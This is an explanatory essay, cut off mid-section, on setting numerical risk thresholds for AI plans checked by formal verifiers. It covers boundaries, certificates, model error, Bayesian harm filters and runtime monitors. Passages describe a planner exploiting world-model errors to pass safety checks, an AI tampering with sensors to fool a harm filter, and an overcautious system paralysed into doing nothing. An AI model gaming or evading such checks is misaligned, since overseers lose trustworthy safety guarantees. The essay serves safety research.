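# Setting tolerated probabilities of boundary violation in verified AI plans

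## What is a tolerated probability of boundary violation, and why is it not zero?

Several AI safety researchers have proposed that a powerful AI system should submit its plans to a checker before it acts. The checker would pass a plan only if it came with a mathematical proof that the plan is sufficiently unlikely to injure people or otherwise intrude on them. Such a proof requires a number for "sufficiently unlikely". The tolerated probability of boundary violation is that number, the highest probability a plan may carry of crossing, without permission, the line between a person (or some other protected entity) and the surroundings. It is often written as ε (epsilon) or called a threshold. A plan here means the whole rule by which the system would choose its actions over a stated period, such as a year of running a power grid.

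Setting a tolerated probability draws on two bodies of work. Computer scientists prove bounds on how often a program or controller can fail, and moral philosophers ask when one person may expose another to a risk.

### Boundaries

The skin is the most familiar boundary. A person takes in the world through eyes, ears, lungs and gut, and acts on it with hands and voice. A knife bypasses these channels and changes the inside of the body.

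In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch generalizes the idea to include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard or a national border. He treats the world as a sequence of states, each depending only on the one before, and divides every state into four parts. The viscera are the interior of the living thing, and the environment is everything outside it. A passive boundary and an active boundary lie between them. The environment mostly controls the passive boundary (the light on the retina, for example), and the interior mostly controls the active boundary (the movement of a hand).

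The two boundary parts form a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens one region off from another. If the blanket is perfect and its state and the interior's are known, observing the environment does not help predict what the interior will do next. Critch calls his blanket "directed" because it has separate channels inward and outward, and "approximate" because real organisms leak. He measures two kinds of leak as information. Infiltration is the information that the environment's present state gives about the next state of the interior and the active boundary, beyond what the interior and the boundary already give. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak outward. Critch also requires that the interior and boundary together make decisions that keep the arrangement going, so a sealed jar does not qualify, even though it has an inside and an outside.

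Critch speculates that such a definition is useful to safety engineers because parties with very different values can still agree on whether a boundary is intact, since information and causation mean the same thing to all of them. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad, has a more practical use for it. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. None of these requires a full account of what people value. He is betting on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which holds that some set of conditions humans can understand is enough to keep catastrophe improbable. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie repeat his analogy that someone who understands nothing about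 music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

This modest aim leaves out some harms. *Safety First*, a short post that collects davidad's statements on the hypothesis, includes his remark that a system guarding boundaries would probably not save people from cancer, because cancer takes place inside the blanket. Violence and pandemics cross it, so the system could act against those. In the dialogue he also accepts that clean air and clean water would need their own conditions. Persuasion seems even harder to handle, because words arrive through the ears, which are the proper channel, whether they inform or manipulate. Critics have objected that boundaries give no way to admit good influences on a mind while shutting out bad ones. No choice of ε solves this problem, because a threshold limits only the events that somebody has managed to define.

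### From wishes to a certified plan

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs in which such a threshold would apply. Each design has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the system's environment, used to calculate what a plan would cause. A specification states formally which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. A verifier produces a certificate, which is a proof that the plan meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

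Harm comes from the effects a system's outputs have in the world, so engineers need a world model to constrain it. Without one, they can only constrain the relation between the system's inputs and outputs, for instance by banning certain strings of text.

The framework is a reaction against relying on tests. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues recall that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) explains that an evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves on a finite list of questions, and a user can always ask something that is not on the list. He wants a bound that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. The number in the bound has to come from outside the AI system, so the definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the specification to encode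 "societal risk criteria", ideally ones that people have settled by collective deliberation.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier post that davidad drafted in December 2022, lays out the steps in order. First, a system helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services called modellers build the world model, and people review it piece by piece, much as programmers review code. Other services, called elicitors, help stakeholders express what they want and what they want to avoid in the model's formal language. Some elicitors instead look for outcomes that satisfy everything on the list but that people would still hate. A learning algorithm then searches inside the model for plans that do well under various weightings of the stakeholders' wishes. A verified simulator looks for ways each plan could go wrong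 and establishes bounds on them. A bargaining solver then picks one plan based on what each stakeholder would gain, and the stakeholders review it before anything runs.

Kolly and Segerie compare the result to an international organisation more than to a single agent. Their sharpest criticism is that nobody has said who the stakeholders in the bargain would be or how much weight each would have. davidad now regards the draft as largely outdated, though his 2024 thesis keeps its main steps under the name "gatekeeper". If the gatekeeper rejects every plan above the threshold ε before the parties choose, ε determines which plans they can bargain over.

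### Two choices inside one inequality

In symbols the requirement is short:

P(violation | plan) ≤ ε

The left side is the probability, calculated in the world model, that at least one violation occurs during the stated period if the system carries out the plan. Dalrymple offers a sample specification with a figure in it. Put into words, it reads:

P(someone comes to harm if the system acts, and that same person would not have if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

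To test a plan, one draws a complete set of unknown facts about the world and runs the model on them twice, once with the AI controller and once with a controller that does nothing. One then compares what happens to each person in the two runs. The plan passes if fewer than one draw in ten thousand contains a person who is harmed in the AI run but not in the other. Dalrymple presents this threshold as an illustration and gives no argument for it.

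The formula makes two debatable ethical choices. It bounds the chance that anyone is harmed, so a draw with one victim counts the same as a draw with a million. It also gives a plan no credit for the people it rescues, because the sum leaves out anyone harmed only in the do-nothing run. Both choices might suit a safeguard against catastrophe, but they suit a hospital's triage system much less well.

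Whoever fills in the inequality has to decide how large an intrusion must be before it counts, and how probable an intrusion of that size may be. Critch's definition does not settle the size, because infiltration comes in degrees. A commenter on davidad's dialogue asks which toxins, and how much of them, one may feed someone before it becomes a violation, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in one's breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. The commenter could think of no single rule that covers all of these, and none of the definitions above supplies one. A blade through the skin is clearly large enough to count. But an intrusion to which the person has agreed does not count, whether it is a surgeon's cut to remove a tumour or, in Critch's example, two paramecia opening their membranes to exchange DNA.

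Whether a plan meets the tolerated probability ε depends on how serious an effect must be to count as a violation. Suppose a delivery robot works in a town for a year, and the world model gives a probability close to 1 that it brushes against somebody, 1 in 200 that it bruises somebody and 1 in 50,000 that it breaks a bone. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the same plan passes if only broken bones count and fails if bruises do. So a published threshold means little without its definition of violation, and a developer who wanted to report a lower ε could do so by counting only more serious harms.

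A tolerated probability also depends on the length of the period it covers. A rate of one catastrophe per thousand years, a figure raised in discussions of the framework, means about a 0.1% chance in any one year, 1% over a decade and nearly 10% over a century.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, as Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Engineers sometimes use it for the probability of an unwanted event, while professional risk analysts more often mean that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. The inequality above uses the probability alone, so severity affects only which events count as violations. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a finer tool, the societal risk curve, which gives a permitted yearly frequency for adverse events of each magnitude. With such a curve, the robot's owner would face one limit for bruises and a much stricter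 one for deaths.

### Why the threshold cannot be zero

A limit of zero has an obvious appeal. If crossing someone's boundary without permission is wrong, why permit any chance of it?

Almost every act carries some chance of harming someone. A person who makes toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour, with a probability of perhaps one in billions. Driving to work poses a greater risk to strangers. A rule against every act with a positive probability of violation would forbid cooking and driving as well as assault, and an AI system under that rule could not dispatch electricity or schedule a delivery van.

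Doing nothing is the one plan that still meets a threshold of zero. In Dalrymple's sample formula, it scores exactly zero because the two runs being compared are identical, so nobody can be harmed in one and unharmed in the other. A zero threshold therefore has the same effect as switching the system off, at least for any task that affects people in an open environment.

Zero is attainable in closed settings. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a range of verifiers, and the most demanding include ones that prove a failure probability of 0 relative to the world model. They also suggest applications such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. However, the world model may be wrong, and a guarantee about what a machine can do is much easier to make absolute than one about what will happen to the people of a town.

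If an absolute prohibition such as "never do X" forbids every act with even a small chance of doing X, it is impossible to obey. If it forbids only acts that are certain to do X, it hardly ever applies, because hardly anything is certain. A workable rule forbids acts whose probability of doing X is above some threshold, and someone has to choose that threshold.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, raises this question as a problem for his own side. He holds that people have natural rights, which he pictures as boundaries that others may not cross without consent. In the fourth chapter he asks how slight a probability of a rights-violating harm one may impose on a person before imposing it is itself a violation. He considers the answer that the permitted probability falls as the harm grows, so that an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm (probability times severity)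 reaches a fixed value, the same for all acts. The natural candidate for that value is the harm of the least serious act that, done for certain, violates a right. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny or a pin violates a right, so the value would have to be tiny. Suppose a death is a billion times worse than the loss of a penny. The rule then forbids any act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone, which again rules out making toast.

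Nozick concludes that it is hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to draw the line. In a footnote, he suspects that the problem lies in the question itself, because any line other than 0 or 1 will look arbitrary if one starts from continuously varying probabilities. A better theory might derive a line from considerations "perpendicular" to probability, or might do without one. He knew of no satisfactory theory of either kind.

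A threshold set at the limit of what science can detect could permit large harms. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, advised against numerical risk estimates for doses below 5 rem in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime above natural background, because no one can detect increased harm there. Hansson argues persuasively that this position is untenable. Epidemiological studies can reliably detect an excess only when it is at least about a tenth of the normal rate. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as coronary disease is about one in ten, so an exposure could add a one-in-a-hundred chance of death for everyone exposed without being detected in any study. That is a hundred times the figure in Dalrymple's sample specification.

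In other work, Hansson traces the difficulty to mainstream moral theories, which deal with acts whose outcomes are determinate and knowable. These theories need to be extended to acts with uncertain outcomes, and he argues that assigning values to probabilistic mixtures of outcomes does not achieve this. He starts instead from each person's presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, which other considerations can override. The default tolerated probability is then zero, and any higher probability needs a justification.

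Judging acts only by how they turn out does not avoid the problem. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* discusses this view as actualism. In one example, an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced before an exceptionally heavy load, with a 50 percent chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. According to actualism, the engineer acted rightly. Actualism may have merit as a way to judge acts afterwards, but it gives no guidance to someone who has to decide beforehand, as a checker always does.

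Nozick also reports a positive argument for a number above zero, from the legal philosopher Charles Fried. Fried suggests that people would agree to a system that lets them impose "normal" risks of death on one another, because each gains the freedom to pursue ends that unavoidably endanger others a little. This supports some tolerance among people who run similar risks for similar gains. It doesn't provide a figure, and it may not apply between an AI system's operator and the people living near its machines, because they may not share risks and gains in this way.

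### Below a threshold, or as safe as possible?

If the probability of violation cannot be zero, a designer might tell the system to choose the available plan with the lowest probability. Given Nozick's argument, not having to pick an arbitrary ε looks like a real advantage.

In an online discussion of the guaranteed safe AI paper, a critic predicted that a sufficiently cautious system would end in paralysis, either doing nothing or locking the world into whichever path is least harmful according to the specification. The outcome depends on which harms the specification counts. If it counts only harms the system causes, doing nothing scores best, but if it counts every violation in the world, the safest plan may be one that controls people closely enough to keep them from hurting each other.

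A defender of the framework agreed that the most likely failure was a system that does nothing, but thought some valuable jobs could avoid this. His example was robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or existing structures, and that speak to people only from a tightly structured script. He also argued that meeting a reasonable limit, such as one catastrophic event per millennium, does not require lock-in, because forcing the world down one particular path narrows the range of possible futures far more than necessary. Once a plan meets the limit, the designer can add other criteria, and he proposed penalising plans that fix more facts about the future than their goal requires. Time limits on the system's objectives would be a further safeguard.

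The critic still objected that most ways of staying below one catastrophe per millennium might be highly undesirable, because "catastrophe" covers only what the specification's writers thought to include. The critic added that penalising extra facts can hurt as well as help, since people want a great many things to stay true that no specification lists, and that a time limit seems to give up the guarantee for everything that happens after it.

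The objection is sound, but it applies at least as strongly to minimisation. A minimiser uses the same incomplete list and optimises harder against it. It would choose a useless plan with a risk of one in ten million over a cure for malaria with a risk of one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that optimisation stops there, because a formal proxy for "harm" tends to diverge from real harm when a strong optimiser keeps optimising against it. A threshold provides that stopping point, but it cannot select a good plan from among those that pass. In the Open Agency Architecture, bargaining among stakeholders does that.

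### The state of the work

Most of the organised effort behind these ideas has come from Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. The programme has a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple's thesis of February 2024 aimed to show, in at least one narrow domain such as balancing an electricity grid, that a gatekeeper could deliver commercially useful AI with quantitative guarantees. He hoped this would help build an international consensus for using the most advanced AI only inside such arrangements. The plan included a "sociotechnical gate", where groups of stakeholders would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether a system should go ahead.

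That plan has changed substantially. ARIA had set aside £18m for a non-profit body to develop the machine-learning part, but its *Funded projects* page now lists that area as cancelled. Dalrymple is now technical adviser, and his successor as director, Ammann, gives two reasons for the change in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, published on 20 May 2026. Frontier AI advanced faster than the first thesis expected, so the £18m went to general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper also came to look less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient instead. ARIA also says events have falsified one hypothesis behind the original scheme, that developers might keep high-risk, dual-use AI from becoming openly available.

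The programme now puts cybersecurity first, with £22m for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Ammann still specifies safety as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and funds research on how affected people might choose acceptable risk levels. The cybersecurity projects may seldom need a bound above zero, because a proof that a program never leaks a key covers every run that the model allows. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical-device systems as later targets. These act on people in the open world, so somebody will have to decide what probability of harm to tolerate.

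## What does a certificate that a plan stays below the threshold prove?

A certificate proves that, in a mathematical model of the world, the plan crosses a protected boundary with probability at most ε. People near the machine get that protection only if the world behaves like the model. So a reader needs to know how the proof works, which models it covers and how likely it is that all of them are wrong.

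### Computing the probability

When a model has finitely many states, a computer can calculate the probability of violation directly. Computer scientists call this probabilistic model checking. The simplest model is a Markov chain, which lists the states and gives a probability for each step from one state to another. A Markov decision process adds choices, such as which way a controller steers or what a pedestrian does.

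Take a delivery plan with three states: running, violated and finished. At each step a running plan continues with probability 0.9, violates a boundary with probability 0.001 and finishes safely with probability 0.099. Let x be the probability that a running plan eventually commits a violation. Either it does so at the next step, or it continues and faces the same prospects again:

x = 0.001 + 0.9x

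This gives x = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01. The risk of the whole plan is ten times the risk of a single step because the plan runs for ten steps on average.

A model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together. Where the model contains choices, the checker can take the highest value over the options, which gives the risk under the worst choice. The checker itself may have bugs. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) addresses this for finite models by extending Storm, an established model checker, to output a short proof with each answer. A separate program, itself proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, checks the proof.

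### A function that never rises on average

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its model has infinitely many states and nobody can list the equations. Engineers can use a supermartingale certificate instead. This is a function B that gives every state a number, roughly a danger score, and meets four conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every state where a violation has occurred.
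- B is at most ε at the start.
- From any state before a violation, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

If such a function exists, the probability of violation is at most ε, however long the plan runs. B behaves like the price of a share that you buy for ε and sell if it ever reaches 1. The price never goes below zero and never rises in expectation, so no rule for selling can give you an expected profit. If the price reached 1 with a probability greater than ε, you would make one, because you would receive more than ε on average. The general form of this result is Ville's inequality.

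In the delivery plan, let B be 1 after a violation, 0 after a safe finish and b while the plan is running. The last condition becomes b ≥ 0.9b + 0.001, so b must be at least 0.01. Setting b = 0.01 proves that the risk is at most 1%, which is the exact risk. Setting b = 0.03 also works but proves only that the risk is at most 3%. Setting b = 0.005 fails because the expected value of B after one step is 0.0055, which is greater than b.

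Finding B may take a great deal of search, but checking it only requires testing the four conditions. Dalrymple wants certificates because an opaque AI system could then do the searching, and people would have to trust only the simple program that checks the result. If the search fails, we still don't know whether the plan is safe, because a safe plan may have no certificate that anyone can find.

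*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) states the conditions on a different scale. Its function starts at no more than 1 and must reach at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, where p is the required probability of staying safe. Multiplying the function by ε = 1 − p gives the version above. A tolerance of zero needs another method, since setting p = 1 on this scale would mean dividing by zero. To prove that a violation cannot happen, engineers use an older, non-probabilistic barrier function, which has to rule out every path into an unsafe state, however improbable.

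### Worst case or average?

Suppose the engineers know only that the delivery plan's violation rate is between 0.001 and 0.002 per step. The chance of continuing is still 0.9. The probability of an eventual violation is then between 0.01 and 0.02, and the specification tolerates 0.015.

If the specification refers to the worst case, the plan has a risk of 0.02 and fails. If it refers to the average, and the engineers consider every rate in the range equally likely, the risk is exactly 0.015 and the plan passes. Since the evidence and the threshold are the same in both cases, a published ε is incomplete without a rule for handling uncertainty.

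A supermartingale certificate can cover the worst case, because b = 0.02 satisfies b ≥ 0.9b + r for every violation rate r in the range. Mallik and Žikelić automate this idea for harder systems. They add the unknown quantity to the state and hold it constant as the system runs, so one certificate for the enlarged system covers every value in the range. Their running example has one position variable and two unknown parameters, and the task is to prove that the system reaches a target region with probability at least 0.9.

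Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to return a set of probability distributions when there is no good basis for choosing one, and they recommend this especially for human behaviour. The model would list the ways a pedestrian might act, and the verifier would have to establish the bound for each. Nobody would then need to guess the probability that the pedestrian steps into the road.

The drawback of the worst-case test is that its result depends on the limits somebody chose for the range. An engineer who widens the range to 0.003 as a precaution raises the worst case to 0.03, although the robot and the town are unchanged. If the list of human behaviour includes deliberately jumping under the wheels, hardly any useful vehicle will pass. Averaging prevents one extreme possibility from ruling out the plan, but it needs weights that may have little evidence to support them. It can also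 mislead, because in the example a plan that just meets the threshold has an even chance of carrying a real risk above it.

The worst case over a published range seems the better choice for a limit meant to prevent catastrophe, because people at risk can look at the range and object if it leaves something out. They would find it much harder to dispute a set of weights.

### Harm that would not have happened otherwise

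Some specifications limit only the harm that the AI system adds. Dalrymple's sample specification does this by comparing what would happen if the system acted with what would happen if it did nothing.

The probabilities of harm with and without the plan do not determine the probability of counterfactual harm. Suppose a resident has a 0.010 chance of injury if an AI system runs the electricity grid and a 0.008 chance if it does nothing. If the same accidents happen either way and the system adds a few more, the probability of counterfactual harm is 0.002. If the system prevents all the old accidents and causes entirely new ones, that probability is 0.010. With ε at 0.005, the plan passes in the first case but fails in the second.

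No experiment can settle which account is right, because nobody experiences both versions. A trial could measure the 0.010 and the 0.008, but the overlap between them has to come from the model's causal assumptions. A certificate for a counterfactual specification therefore depends more on the model than one that only limits injuries.

Doing nothing can also be too lenient a baseline. If an AI system controlling a hospital ventilator kills a patient through a careless adjustment, the death does not count, because the patient would also have died if the system had done nothing. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a definition that handles this case better. An action causes harm if the person ends up below a default level of welfare and a different action would have left them better off. If the default is competent care, the careless death counts. However, someone has to choose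 the default for every setting in which the system works, and the appendix presents the definition only as a starting point.

### Bounds and estimates

A sound bound is a number that the probability in the model is guaranteed not to exceed. Many practical methods give only an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran forever, and it may be too low whenever the computation stops.

For the delivery plan, one way to solve x = 0.001 + 0.9x is to start with x = 0 and keep substituting. The results are 0.001, 0.0019, 0.00271 and so on, rising towards 0.01. After ten rounds the estimate is about 0.0065. If the threshold were 0.008, an engineer who stopped there would approve a plan that should fail. A certificate check would catch the mistake, because b = 0.0065 violates the condition that B must not rise on average.

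Simulation can also miss rare violations. If a plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violation, 1,000 simulated runs will show no violation about 90% of the time. Runs without a violation can still be used to calculate an upper bound on the probability, but small thresholds require many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. For one in a billion, it takes about three billion.

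Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 7 adds a deliberate search for failures. Level 8 adds a measure of how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound, and level 10 gives one with a proof short enough for people to read. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

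The revised version of Dalrymple's thesis also accepts level 7, so some of its "certificates" would be records of a randomised calculation. The checker would confirm that the steps were valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, so a developer could not choose convenient ones. The record would still not prove that the probability is below ε. If ε is a legal limit, the law should specify whether such a record counts.

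### When the model is wrong

Even a sound bound holds only inside the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse this problem for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose a certificate puts the probability of violation at one in a billion (10⁻⁹), but the world model has a 0.001 chance of being wrong in some way that matters, and violation then has a probability of 0.01. Model error adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ to the risk. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the certified figure, and if a violation did happen, the cause would almost certainly be an error in the model.

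Ord and colleagues collect indirect evidence on whether 0.001 is too pessimistic. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model estimates that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received the scrutiny that leading ones do. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on getting the dose right. None of these figures measures the reliability of an engineering model, and many of the errors were probably harmless. But they suggest that 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for careful work, and perhaps too low for a model of a whole town.

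Ord and colleagues divide the possible faults into errors of calculation, of model and of theory. Certificates guard well against errors of calculation if a machine checks them. Mallik and Žikelić, for example, print a function that is supposed to certify a random walk against every possible controller, and they invite readers to confirm it by inspection. The function fails as printed because it can rise in expectation. A controller may add 0.6 to the position at each step, while the other terms subtract at most 0.5 on average, so the position can drift upwards, and the function grows with position. This is probably a slip in the write-up and does not affect their theorem, but a mechanical checker would have rejected the example.

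A proof checker cannot detect what the model omits. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted between 4 and 8. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. A certificate based on that model could have been mathematically flawless despite the omission.

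A safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, contained a subtler error. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. The analysis, which was influential, put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. Tegmark and Bostrom did find a gap, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but observers can only exist where their planet has survived. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. P(X | not A) is often small, but before the correction nobody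 had grounds to say how small.

When a plan's certified risk is one in a billion, nearly every model error that matters means the true risk is higher than certified, because it can be lower by at most one in a billion. With a certified risk of 30%, a wrong model could just as easily have overstated the risk.

Another answer, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit and can include its own uncertainty. In a footnote, they suppose that the model has a probability of at most q of being wrong at each step, so a plan proved safe stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. This bound is correct but gives weak assurance over long periods. If q is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 92% after a day. A model also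 can't include every way it might be wrong, because estimating q takes a further argument, which may also be mistaken.

Unlike the laws of physics in a collider safety report, an AI plan may have been selected for passing its safety check. A planner may search through millions of plans for one that scores well and passes. If the model contains an error, the search will tend to find plans that exploit it, because they look safe and score well in the model but not in reality. For a plan from a powerful search, P(X | not A) could be far above 0.01. At 0.5, the total risk in the example would be about 1 in 2,000, however low a bound the certificate proved.

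### How small a threshold is worth certifying?

Model error puts a floor under the risk that any certificate can support. With the figures used above (a 0.001 chance that the model is wrong and a 0.01 chance of violation if it is), the totals are:

| Certified bound | Risk that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
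| 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Tightening the threshold from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ makes people much safer, but tightening it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ lowers their risk by less than a tenth and may rule out useful plans or make the proof much harder to find. Once ε is well below the floor, improving the model is a better use of effort than lowering ε further.

Whoever sets the threshold should start from the total risk that people will tolerate and subtract an allowance for model error. If they tolerate 10⁻⁴ in total and the allowance is 10⁻⁵, the certificate has to prove that the probability of violation under the model is at most about 9 × 10⁻⁵. If they tolerate only 10⁻⁶, no certificate based on this model can be enough, because the allowance alone exceeds that total. The developer must then find a better model, limit the damage the system could do if the model is wrong, or not carry out the plan.

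The best way to lower the floor is to add an independent argument. If two models each have a 0.001 chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the floor falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Ord and colleagues praise a study of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. Several physical theories imply that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would be as dangerous as the collider's, and the Earth has survived cosmic rays for billions of years. If they were both stable and neutral, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars that we still observe. Two teams of AI modellers using the same training data would produce much less independent arguments.

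The floor is lowest where people built the whole environment themselves, as with a program running on a known processor. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even there, attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, concluded that quantitative methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave.

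### Bounding harm without knowing the right model

A probabilistic shield is a filter that blocks any action with too high a probability of violation. It usually requires the correct model of the environment. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a filter can guarantee when the system has only data and a list of candidate theories.

They imagine a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the true theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its forecasts, the majority may outweigh the member who correctly foresees harm. If it adopts the most pessimistic forecast, the true risk cannot be higher than that forecast. Real theories are not equally credible, so the system uses Bayes' rule to calculate how credible each one is given the data. It can then ignore pessimistic theories that fit the data very badly.

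The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes. For each theory, the system multiplies its credence in the theory by the probability of harm the theory predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the probability of harm predicted by that theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

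An agent's own actions change what it observes, so the other result, which drops this assumption, matters more in practice. The system ranks its theories by credence. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined credence of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound is then:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm predicted by any theory kept

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at all times and for every action, provided α is smaller than δ times the initial credence in the true theory. The proof uses the same reasoning as the share price example above. One divided by the credence in the true theory never rises in expectation, so the data are unlikely ever to push that credence far below its initial value.

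The result holds only if the true theory is on the list from the start with a credence above zero. It also needs exact credences, which usually take too much computation to obtain. The method is also very cautious. If the true theory starts with a credence of 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000, so some very implausible theories can block an action. If the filter allows actions with up to a probability C of harm, the guarantee for a single action is only about C + δ. Someone who wants a total of one in a million must make δ smaller than that, which lets even less plausible theories block actions. The method still relies on the list containing the true theory, and the chance that it doesn't sets a floor on the total risk that anyone can claim.

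Bengio and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Ten yes-or-no features describe each lever, and a hidden pattern determines which features increase the reward. If a reward goes above a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games with each filter. The system began by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely.

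With α close to 0, the filter rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the filter rejected few actions, and the agent often died. At values in between, the filter did about as well as one that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guarantee applies only at the cautious end, since a δ of 5% requires α below about 0.00005 here. With a large α, the filter usually underestimated the risk of the actions that mattered most, those with a true probability of harm of 0.5. The experiment supports the theorem, but it also shows that getting the guarantee can mean giving up most of the reward.

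The paper also points out that, while the sensors work, a theory about actual harm and a theory about what the sensors register as harm make the same predictions. If someone disables the sensors, the new data favour the theory about sensor readings, which is wrong. With a small enough α, however, the filter very probably keeps both theories for as long as the sensors work. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the filter may be able to block the first attempt.

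### Watching for a broken certificate

Engineers can also check the model against events while the plan runs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that tests whether a running system's certificate still holds. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that B will rise by more than the certificate permits. As long as the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make money on average. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 units, so by Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

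The 5% does not cover missed alarms, so the tests measured those by changing each system after certifying it. In a model of a heated building that lost 8% of its heating, the best of three monitors detected the loss in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, and the other two never did. When the loss was 12%, the best monitor needed only 732 observations. In one setting of a model of tanks that sometimes burst, none of the monitors raised an alarm in 50 runs. Weakening a standard linear controller by 5% made the certificate's condition fail at every step, yet each monitor detected the change in fewer than half of the runs.

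The monitors were also tested on 16 neural certificates, in which a neural network serves as B alongside a learned controller. Under altered conditions, the best monitor raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the others in about 11%. These figures are harder to interpret because the alterations may not have invalidated every certificate.

Small errors in the model are the hardest to detect. Under Giacobbe and colleagues' theoretical guarantee, halving the size of a persistent departure from the model quadruples the number of observations needed to detect it. A monitor also needs a function B that rises gradually as danger approaches. In the three-state delivery plan, B rises only when a violation occurs, so the monitor could not detect a problem until somebody had been hurt. Dalrymple's thesis includes this general kind of monitoring and a slower but safer backup controller that takes over when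 the system can no longer verify its main plan.

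## How have regulators of other dangerous technologies chosen such numbers?

Regulators of nuclear power, factories and aircraft have had to set numerical limits on risk for decades. They have drawn on four kinds of evidence: the risks people already take, the risks people say they would tolerate, the dangers of ordinary life, and the cost of extra safety. Most published limits combine several of these.

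### The risks people already run

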